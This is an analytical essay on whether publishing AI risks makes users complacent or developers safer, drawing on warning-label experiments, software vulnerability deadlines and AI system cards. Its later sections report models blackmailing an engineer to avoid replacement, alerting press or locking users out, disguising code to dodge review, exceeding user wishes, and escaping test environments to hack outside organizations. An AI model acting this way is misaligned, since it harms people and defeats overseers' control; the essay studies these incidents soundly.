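Differences between people who choose protection and those who don't may explain much of the disagreement, because risk compensation turns up more often in observational studies than in randomized trials. A trial of HIV prevention pills shows how such differences can mislead. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, studied 2,408 men who have sex with men and transgender women, who took either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. Those who believed they were taking the drug reported more partners than those who believed they were taking the placebo (12.8 against 7.7 over three months). This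 difference existed before anyone had taken a pill, so it was not evidence of compensation.

Among participants who had not been having receptive sex without a condom, those who believed they were on the drug were no more likely to start (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). The interval includes moderate changes in either direction, and everyone in the trial received monthly counseling about risk. People who take the pills outside a trial know they have the real drug. Rojas Castro and colleagues report some signs that condom use declines among them, perhaps mainly among men who were already having sex without one, but found no evidence that such changes undo the benefit of the pills.

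So some people probably do partly compensate for safety measures by taking more risk, but the measures usually help anyway. Even the strong theory of risk compensation, in which people take more risk when they feel safer, gives little support to the idea that publishing risks makes people careless. A launch disclosure should make people more careful, because it shows that the product is more dangerous than they may have thought. It can cause carelessness through risk compensation only if people find it reassuring, for instance because they assume that a company that describes a danger in such detail must have it under control.

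Suppose a person lets an AI agent handle email and will accept a 2% chance per month that it leaks something private. The person believes each task carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, so they give the agent 20 tasks a month. The real risk is 1 in 500 per task. The developer then publishes a system card.

| How the user reads the card | Risk per task the user believes in | Tasks per month | Actual leaks per 100 such users per month |
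|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read it | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| As a warning that the risk is 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 10 | 2 |
| As a sign that the developer has the risk under control | 1 in 2,000 | 40 | 8 |

The same card halves or doubles the harm, depending on how people read it. If the developer also introduces a safeguard that cuts the real risk to 1 in 1,000, the reassured users suffer 4 leaks per 100 users, as many as before the card. This illustrates Peltzman's argument, but it assumes that users adjust completely, as the thermostat does. If reassurance led them to increase their use only from 20 tasks to 24, the safeguard would still reduce leaks from 4 to 2.4.

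### What chatbot users do after a warning

Experiments on AI warnings could in principle show which reading is more common. The warning most people have seen is ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and two experiments suggest that it does very little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The estimate is imprecise enough that the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much.

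Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had Americans read a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, written mostly by ChatGPT. The standard notice changed neither their trust in AI nor how much they agreed with the article's claims. A longer text explaining why AI can be biased or invent things lowered their trust in AI in general, but people who read it before the article still accepted the article's claims about as much as everyone else. Correcting the specific claims worked better, and in the second experiment only the correction and the explanation together removed the article's influence entirely.

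So people who say they trust AI less may still believe what it tells them. The largest experiment found something similar with a more personal subject. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such agreement can damage relationships and well-being.

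The plain AI label had no detectable effect. People who saw either of the two stronger labels trusted the chatbot less, thought it less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they were not significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologize or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the AI without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection.

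The results are at least as consistent with the labels having had a slight effect on both people's opinions of the chatbot and its influence on them. The strongest label reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The confidence interval for the second also includes a reduction of 0.20, which is larger than the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The outcomes were ratings people gave right after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologized.

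Two smaller studies looked at behavior more directly. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence behind an AI system's claims about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not change significantly. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool in which a second AI model checked each exchange and flagged problems such as flattery or claims that were likely made up. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, and one reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered. But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to a visible change in behavior overall. Both samples were so small that the studies could easily have missed a modest change.

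These results give little support to the fear that warnings make users careless, since people mostly trusted the AI less after a warning or felt the same as before. The best evidence that warnings increase trust is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people, and one respondent wrote that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey's ratings don't establish such an effect. People who had seen no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as people who had seen one, so the question evidently didn't measure much. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that telling people a chatbot is artificial may deepen their trust in it, but offers no experiment of its own.

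Some disclosures change what people do. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious. In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who saw accuracy scores chose better AI systems, though they handed about as many decisions to AI as people who saw none. The scores became less useful as poor systems grew more common. When nine in ten systems were poor, people with scores still picked a poor one far more often than necessary.

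Unlike a disclaimer, an accuracy score helps users choose a product. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is true of every chatbot, so it gives users no reason to switch and doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt. The correction that worked for Spearing and colleagues was also specific. A system card contains plenty of specific information, such as how often prompt injection succeeds, that could help users choose between products if rivals published comparable figures. However, none of these experiments gave people a system card, and the longest lasted two weeks, which is too short to detect normalization that would take months or years of launches.

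### Whether published risks reach the pages people use

The experimenters made sure that people saw the warning, but users outside the laboratory may not see one at all. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked chatbot models released from 2022 to early 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted how many answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

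The models improved as disclaimers became less common, so the fall may not be only normalization. In a parallel test with medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers. The researchers also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, which makes the drop look larger. They tested the models through developer interfaces, so the study did not cover fixed notices in the apps. The distribution of the remaining disclaimers is harder to defend. Across all years, they were more common in answers about mental health (12.6%) than in answers about emergencies (4.8%) or drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do harm quickly.

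In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. If so, they expect warnings to put customers off, though the trust experiments would predict the opposite in the long run. The chatbot experiments suggest that removing a one-line notice would gain a company little trust and cause users to lose little protection.

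More specific risks can appear in one document but be weakened or missing in another. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Ball (2026, *This Week In AI Docs*) picked six risks from its prospectus that might affect a user's decisions and looked for them on the pages users see. Only one, that Claude can invent facts, appeared there just as specifically. Four appeared in a weaker form or only in research posts, and one appeared only in the prospectus. For example, the help page on age checks describes systems for detecting users under 18, while Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that minors have got past them.

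Ball chose the risks and scored them alone, and companies write a prospectus, unlike a system card, for investors, who can sue if it leaves out something important. Still, the same gap could easily open between a system card and an app, as it did when OpenAI's launch post for Atlas sent readers to an older product's card. A user who never opens the card probably won't become more careful or more complacent because of it, unless someone who has read it changes the product or explains the risk where the user will see it.

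## Whether software makers fix flaws faster when the flaws are published

Software makers, unlike drug makers, can usually repair a product after selling it, so software security is a more direct test of whether publishing a danger leads a company to remove it.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early days of computing, people who found a security flaw typically told only the maker or nobody, and the maker could ignore the flaw indefinitely. Frustrated researchers began publishing full technical details, notably on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. This embarrassed makers into acting, but attackers could read the details too.

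The usual compromise is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which gives the maker a private report and some time to fix the flaw before publication. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team started in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software from any company, settled on a 90-day limit.

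### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models a body such as CERT that sets a deadline for publishing a flaw, and a software maker that then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the maker more. A few attackers find the flaw on their own and do some harm while it is secret, but attacks do much more harm once it is public. The maker bears only part of this harm, so without a deadline it takes longer to patch than is best overall. Publication makes delay more expensive for the maker, but it also helps attackers until the patch arrives.

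This example uses invented numbers to show how these forces interact. Suppose a patch that takes *t* days costs the maker $14.4 million divided by *t*, so a 60-day patch costs $240,000 and a 120-day patch costs $120,000. Suppose also that attacks do $10,000 of harm a day while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public, and that the maker bears a tenth of the harm.

| When the finder publishes | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Harm from attacks | Total |
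|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 60 | $240,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,640,000 |
| After 30 days | Day 60 | $240,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,740,000 |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | $240,000 | $600,000 | $840,000 |
| After 90 days | Day 90 | $160,000 | $900,000 | $1,060,000 |
| Never | Day 120 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,320,000 |

If the flaw stays secret, the maker waits until day 120 to patch it, because until then each extra day of delay saves it more than the $1,000 it loses to attacks. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs the maker $4,000, so it releases a patch by day 60. Immediate publication therefore halves the time to a patch but costs twice as much overall as never publishing. The best deadline is 60 days, the shortest one the maker will meet. A shorter deadline would leave customers exposed without getting them a patch any sooner.

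The best deadline also depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. In this example, it would be 30 days if patches cost a quarter as much and 120 days if they cost four times as much.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested the model's main assumption about makers in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a maker releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. Publishing the flaw raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

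If flaws are two and a half times as likely to get a patch on any given day, they get patched sooner, but the number eventually patched may not be two and a half times as high. If an unpatched flaw has a 1% chance of a patch each day, half of such flaws will have one by day 69. With a 2.5% chance, half will have one by day 28. Most flaws may get a patch in the end at either rate, but the higher rate gives attackers less time to use them.

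Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so it may matter who publishes. But nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. A researcher might go public because the maker has stopped answering, which would make publication look less effective than it is. A researcher might also go public because a patch is nearly ready, which would make publication look more effective than it is.

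Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from 2001 to 2003 that the original researchers had shared. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed open longer than flaws that only the maker knew about. The post suggests this is because finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private flaws took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a later version.

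This conclusion appears to be backwards. In this kind of model, a multiplier above 1 normally means that patches arrive sooner. The post's other results fit that reading, since severe flaws and open-source software also have multipliers above 1, and Arora and colleagues found that both get patches sooner. Read this way, private flaws were about 35% more likely than public ones to be patched on a given day. That average combines years with opposite effects. For a flaw of average severity, the post's coefficients imply that privacy multiplied the daily chance of a patch by about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. The post's analysis doesn't support the 2010 result, but its model fits the data too poorly to overturn that result.

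A study of 473 flaws that attackers had used, by the security firms Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, gives evidence that publication can help attackers. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, attackers got an average head start of 47 days when someone released working attack code before a patch existed. Companies were also slower to deal with such flaws, even after the patch came out. About a third of the flaws had attack code before a patch.

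This is compatible with the finding by Arora and colleagues, because the security firms measured how fast customers installed patches, not how fast makers wrote them. The firms also studied the release of attack code, which helps attackers more than a general description does. Some of the head start may not be real, since published code also helps antivirus firms recognize attacks they would otherwise have missed. Together, the two studies fit the model's assumptions fairly well, but neither measures whether users end up safer overall.

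### Google's 90-day rule

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let software makers decide when to publish flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Under its 90-day rule, the team publishes a flaw on day 90 if the maker has not released a patch. If the maker releases one in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A maker that has nearly finished a patch can get 14 extra days, but the deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

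By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so makers had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. Makers also seemed to be getting faster. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, calculated that the average fix took 67 days for flaws reported in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021.

The trend is weak evidence because every maker in the figures faced the same deadline, so there is no comparison group. The number of fixed flaws in the sample also fell from 199 to 63, and Schoen warns that changes in what the team chose to examine could have moved the averages. A comparison within one maker is more persuasive. Google Project Zero says that one company, which it does not name, responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another unnamed company doubled how often it released security updates because of the policy.

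Makers' averages also differ in a way that fits the model. Microsoft averaged 83 days, close to the limit, and needed the extra 14 days for 15 of its 80 flaws. Schoen attributes this partly to Microsoft's monthly patch schedule. The Linux developers averaged 25 days, so the deadline probably made little difference to them.

Some of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some makers fix the flaws it reports before flaws reported without a deadline. It hopes that more researchers will set deadlines, so that makers fix the most dangerous flaws first. But deadlines alone don't give a maker more engineers, so some repairs would still have to wait even if every report had a deadline.

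The team also argues that the 95 unpatched flaws gave attackers little help, because attacking a modern phone or browser usually requires combining several flaws, and patches tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This is plausible for the difficult targets the team prefers but less convincing for a flaw that works on its own.

### When accepting flaws helps to fix them

A patch doesn't protect anyone until it reaches their device. A chip company might fix its driver in March, but a phone maker that uses the driver might not pass on the fix until autumn. In July 2025 Willis, of Project Zero, announced a trial meant to shorten this delay. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the product's name, its maker, the date of the report and the deadline, but not the technical details. Phone makers can then ask their supplier about the fix, and anyone can measure how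 long the fix takes.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had mixed feelings about the trial. Willis conceded that some makers would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could fix, but he hoped the industry now agreed that the mere existence of flaws is "neither surprising nor alarming".

Willis wants people to stop being shocked that a product has a flaw and to pay attention to how long the maker leaves it open, which the public can see. Without that public timing, accepting flaws as normal would sound like an invitation to live with the danger. Companies that lose customers whenever someone finds a flaw have a reason to discourage people from looking, or to keep quiet about the flaws that are found. If customers expect flaws and judge companies on their repairs, a prompt patch can improve a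 company's reputation.

People can therefore accept that a kind of risk exists while becoming less tolerant of each example of it. By this standard, a software industry hasn't normalized the risk if no one is alarmed by a new flaw but nearly every maker fixes it within 90 days. Willis doesn't measure public attitudes, though, so it's unclear whether greater acceptance helped makers fix flaws faster or merely developed alongside better habits.

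### The flood of AI-found flaws in 2026

A disclosure deadline works only if someone has time to fix the flaw before it passes. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline in the three years that Schoen studied. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and by late May had reported more than four times as many flaws to open-source projects. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because of its hacking ability.

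Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. Its model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Experts checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

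Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the May figures for reports and patches. The November figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and cover flaws of every severity.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
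| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without one nearly tripled. A low share is partly to be expected, because many of the November reports were recent. But the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22 ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about three-fifths would still have been open in November. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and some reports were duplicates, so the true share is probably somewhat higher, though still far below Project Zero's 95.5%.

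The main problem seems to be a shortage of people rather than of pressure. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but only 75 of 530 such flaws had been patched by then, so the average presumably covered the quick cases. Businesses using another Claude model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers.

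Outsiders also had trouble checking the results. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger, where it first publishes a code computed from each report and later the report itself, so that anyone can check that the text hasn't changed.

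Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's dashboard for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws. He counted 202 fixed flaws where the dashboard showed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic (2026) reported in *About this dashboard* that it later lowered some of its totals after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but Garrity and Anthropic agree that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

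The strain extended beyond one company's reports. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 1,500 high or critical flaws published in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. It also reports that the network equipment maker Cisco had begun to combine related flaws into single notices. That may save customers time, but the number of notices can then fall even if the number of flaws does not.

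Anthropic responded in November by shortening its deadlines. From January 1, 2027, makers will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others, instead of 90 for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that AI can help write fixes, and that when one model finds a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

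Both reasons fit the model by Arora, Telang and Xu. Cheaper fixes shorten the best deadline. Rediscovery makes secrecy less valuable, so publishing too early does less damage. If attacks on the secret flaw in the earlier example cost $30,000 a day rather than $10,000, choosing a 30-day deadline over a 60-day one would add $300,000 to the total instead of $900,000. But a volunteer with a hundred reports waiting may find each fix more expensive than before, which calls for a longer deadline.

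Anthropic's own backlog suggests that this is a serious concern. Anthropic was still holding back serious flaws whose 90 days had expired, and it gave their maintainers 30 more. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already gone unfixed past a limit three times as long as the new one. Anthropic spared users some exposure by not publishing on time, but it also showed maintainers that it might not enforce the deadline. Its new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and calls for agreeing on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

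### What a system card lacks

Software disclosure deadlines work best when an outsider has found the flaw, a publication date is approaching and a fix is possible. AI launch disclosures usually lack at least one of these. The developer normally runs the tests and reports the results. Even an outside tester such as METR, which let Anthropic edit its draft, is in a weaker position than Project Zero, which can publish without the maker's consent.

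The timing also differs. Makers nearly always patched the flaws Project Zero reported before they were published, so the threat of publication prompted most of the fixes. An AI developer faces that threat only before a launch. Afterward, a weakness in a published card is more like one of the 95 flaws that Project Zero published without a patch, except that there is no missed deadline to show that the developer failed.

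A card helps attackers less than a full technical report would, because an attack's success rate doesn't show how to carry it out. But the card also gives engineers outside the company less to work with. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, may have no complete fix, so a deadline for removing them would either be meaningless or amount to a ban on the product.

Developers could still set deadlines for narrower repairs, such as blocking a particular jailbreak or cutting off a browser agent's access to the user's bank account. A developer that publishes a weakness of this kind at launch could name a date by which it will fix the problem or withdraw the feature, and let an outsider repeat the original test on that date. So far, the companies whose browser agents Trail of Bits audited have declined even ordinary coordinated disclosure, so their customers don't know when to expect a fix.

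## Whether AI developers copy one another's disclosures

AI developers seldom face an outsider who has set a date for publishing findings about their models, but they do compete with each other. If publishing known risks raises standards, a developer that reports more tests and worse results should eventually lead its rivals to publish more and release their models more carefully.

### What each developer publishes

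A comparison from July 2026 listed the system card for Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages, the one for GPT-5.6 at 77 and the one for Gemini 3 at 26. These figures are about right. The version of Anthropic's card updated on June 25 ends at page 317, though an archive page, Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, also lists 319. The final version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 9, has 80 pages, and the 77 probably refers to the card that OpenAI published with a limited preview on June 26. The 26 pages are probably Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers only severe risks. Google also published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, so the comparison undercounts Google's disclosures.

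The documents also cover different things. Anthropic devotes 56 pages to capability scores and 34 to the model's welfare, neither of which has much bearing on danger to anyone else. But its chapter on whether the model behaves as intended takes up 119 pages, more than OpenAI's entire card. Anthropic also gives prompt injection about eight pages, compared with less than one in OpenAI's card. Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked many things that Anthropic provides.

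| Model | When its safety document appeared | Length | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | About three weeks after release | Short | Little detail on dangerous capabilities |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Never | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | At release | About 120 pages | Blackmail in a test scenario |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | The following month | Short | xAI launched the model with no card |
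| GPT-5 (August 2025) | At release | About 60 pages | OpenAI treated its main version as a high biological and chemical risk |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | The same month | Probably 26 pages, plus a model card | Google found that it reached none of its danger thresholds |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | At release | 317 pages | Worse answers in some conversations about suicide |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | With the preview, then in full | 80 pages | More likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted |

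The late and missing cards in the table are all from 2025. xAI had resisted longest, but *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with an extensive card. Publishing a safety document with a major model therefore seems to be a norm, which the slower developers adopted after the leaders did.

Developers agree much less on what goes into the document. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 cards and found that developers often run different tests, or run the same test under conditions that make the scores hard to compare. Google gives outsiders less to check than the other two. Mowshowitz complained that Google does not name the outside organizations that tested Gemini 3, so nobody can ask them whether it described their findings fairly. OpenAI's card names the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers.

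Developers also document newer models by referring to the documentation for older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the danger tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which is reasonable because Flash is the weaker model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, which is harder to defend because a new version may have new limitations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a full card for each may be too much to expect, but readers now have to consult several documents to learn the risks of one model.

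Two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, published embarrassing findings about their own models at launch, within a month of each other. OpenAI reported in the first of six points at the front of its card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted, though it added that this remained rare. It also reported that the models did worse at avoiding gory content, with scores of 0.71 for the largest and 0.59 for the smallest, against 0.80 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic described one occasion when its model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

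### The Transparency Index

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has tracked how much AI companies disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, from the energy used in training to the names of outside testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, in 2025.

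The index itself changed between 2024 and 2025, so the lower scores are weaker evidence against a race to the top than they seem. Its researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Only seven companies submitted reports on themselves, down from 14, and submitting one tends to raise a company's score. Wan and colleagues list six companies that lost a total of 93 points. Mistral and Meta account for 66 of those points, and OpenAI for 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points each, which the new indicators alone could explain.

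The index is also an imprecise measure of how openly companies disclose risks. Only ten of its 100 indicators fall under its headings for a model's risks and the measures against them, so a company could write a far better system card and barely raise its score. Anthropic publishes the longest cards, but it did not submit a report in 2025 and earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the model's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, despite the lengthy card. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep training data secret that don't apply to the results of a blackmail test.

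The rankings are more informative than the average. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all large developers that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low rank but gain little from a high one. Imitation for that reason would bring low-ranked companies up to the middle without moving any company higher, and it might let leaders fall back. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

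### How rivals received candid findings

The most famous result in any system card is probably from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. In a test set at a fictional company, the model worked as an assistant and read emails suggesting that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system shared the model's values, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

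News coverage of the blackmail result focused on Claude. Rival developers had no obvious reason to run the same test on their own models, since a similar result would have brought them bad publicity too. Anthropic ran a version of the test on 16 models from several companies and published the results in June 2025. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

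OpenAI came closest to joining in. That summer, it and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic reported that all the models it studied, from both companies, would at least sometimes try to blackmail their operator. OpenAI deserves some credit for agreeing to be tested by a competitor that was likely to look for this behavior, though it did not choose the test.

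The blackmail scenario has no section of its own in the 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 or Fable 5. A scenario this well known is a poor test of a model that has read about it, which may explain the omission better than the developers forgetting about it. Both developers now spend pages on whether their models can tell that they are being tested.

The Opus 4 card also reported that the model, when told to act boldly and given the right tools, might lock users out of systems or email the press and the police about apparent wrongdoing. Emad Mostaque, a competitor and the founder of Stability AI, used this finding against Anthropic, publicly urging the company to turn the behavior off as though it were an intended feature. Within weeks, an independent developer, Theo Browne, built a test for the same behavior and found it in other companies' models.

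In both cases, the company that published first took the blame for a problem that Anthropic or an outsider later showed was common. A developer deciding whether to publish its next unfavorable result could reasonably expect to be blamed for the first few weeks, though Anthropic continued to publish such results.

Developers do borrow one another's methods when less embarrassment is at stake. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic used tests by OpenAI researchers to measure how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports on the same question in the GPT-5.6 card. This copying makes the cards easier to compare, but the method spread through published research and had little to do with OpenAI's candor about any particular flaw.

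### The July 2026 disclosures

In the clearest case of one disclosure prompting another, Hugging Face reported on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, as Willison recounts. It did not yet know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had compromised Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills.

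OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day when it saw signs of trouble, and had identified three incidents by the next day. On July 30 it reported that Claude models under test had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. It commended OpenAI for publishing and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

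Anthropic named its rival as the reason it acted, and it did so within two days. This is stronger evidence of influence than two similar system cards, which could have similar causes. Anthropic also reported intrusions that might otherwise never have come out, since the two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed them. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for months before the rival gave it a reason to look.

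Anthropic had less to lose by disclosing second, though. After July 21 an incident of this kind no longer set a company apart, and by the logic of unraveling, silence had started to look worse. Going second also let Anthropic compare its incident favorably with OpenAI's. It pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw, whereas its own had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. The comparison did little for its press coverage. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) was much the same as that of the network's story about OpenAI.

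The UK AI Security Institute followed on August 4 by disclosing an incident from its own testing of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had covered 141,006 test runs, and the wider one about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face break-in with a plan for preventing another. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

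Both companies also turned to the same outside evaluator. OpenAI said on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models had behaved and publish their terms and findings. Anthropic said the next day that it was in talks with METR about a similar review, and a month later it was still planning one. In October METR published a separate review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be more dangerous. But examples that Anthropic showed METR and withheld from the public version of its Risk Report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

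An outsider's access to the unpublished material matters more than another hundred pages in a system card would. Someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and only an outsider who had seen the rest could say so.

### Why this was not launch disclosure

All of these disclosures were about incidents involving models under test, one of which OpenAI never meant to release. The pressure to publish also differed from the pressure at a launch, because an incident usually has a victim who can disclose it first, as Hugging Face did, and it gives rivals something specific to search their logs for.

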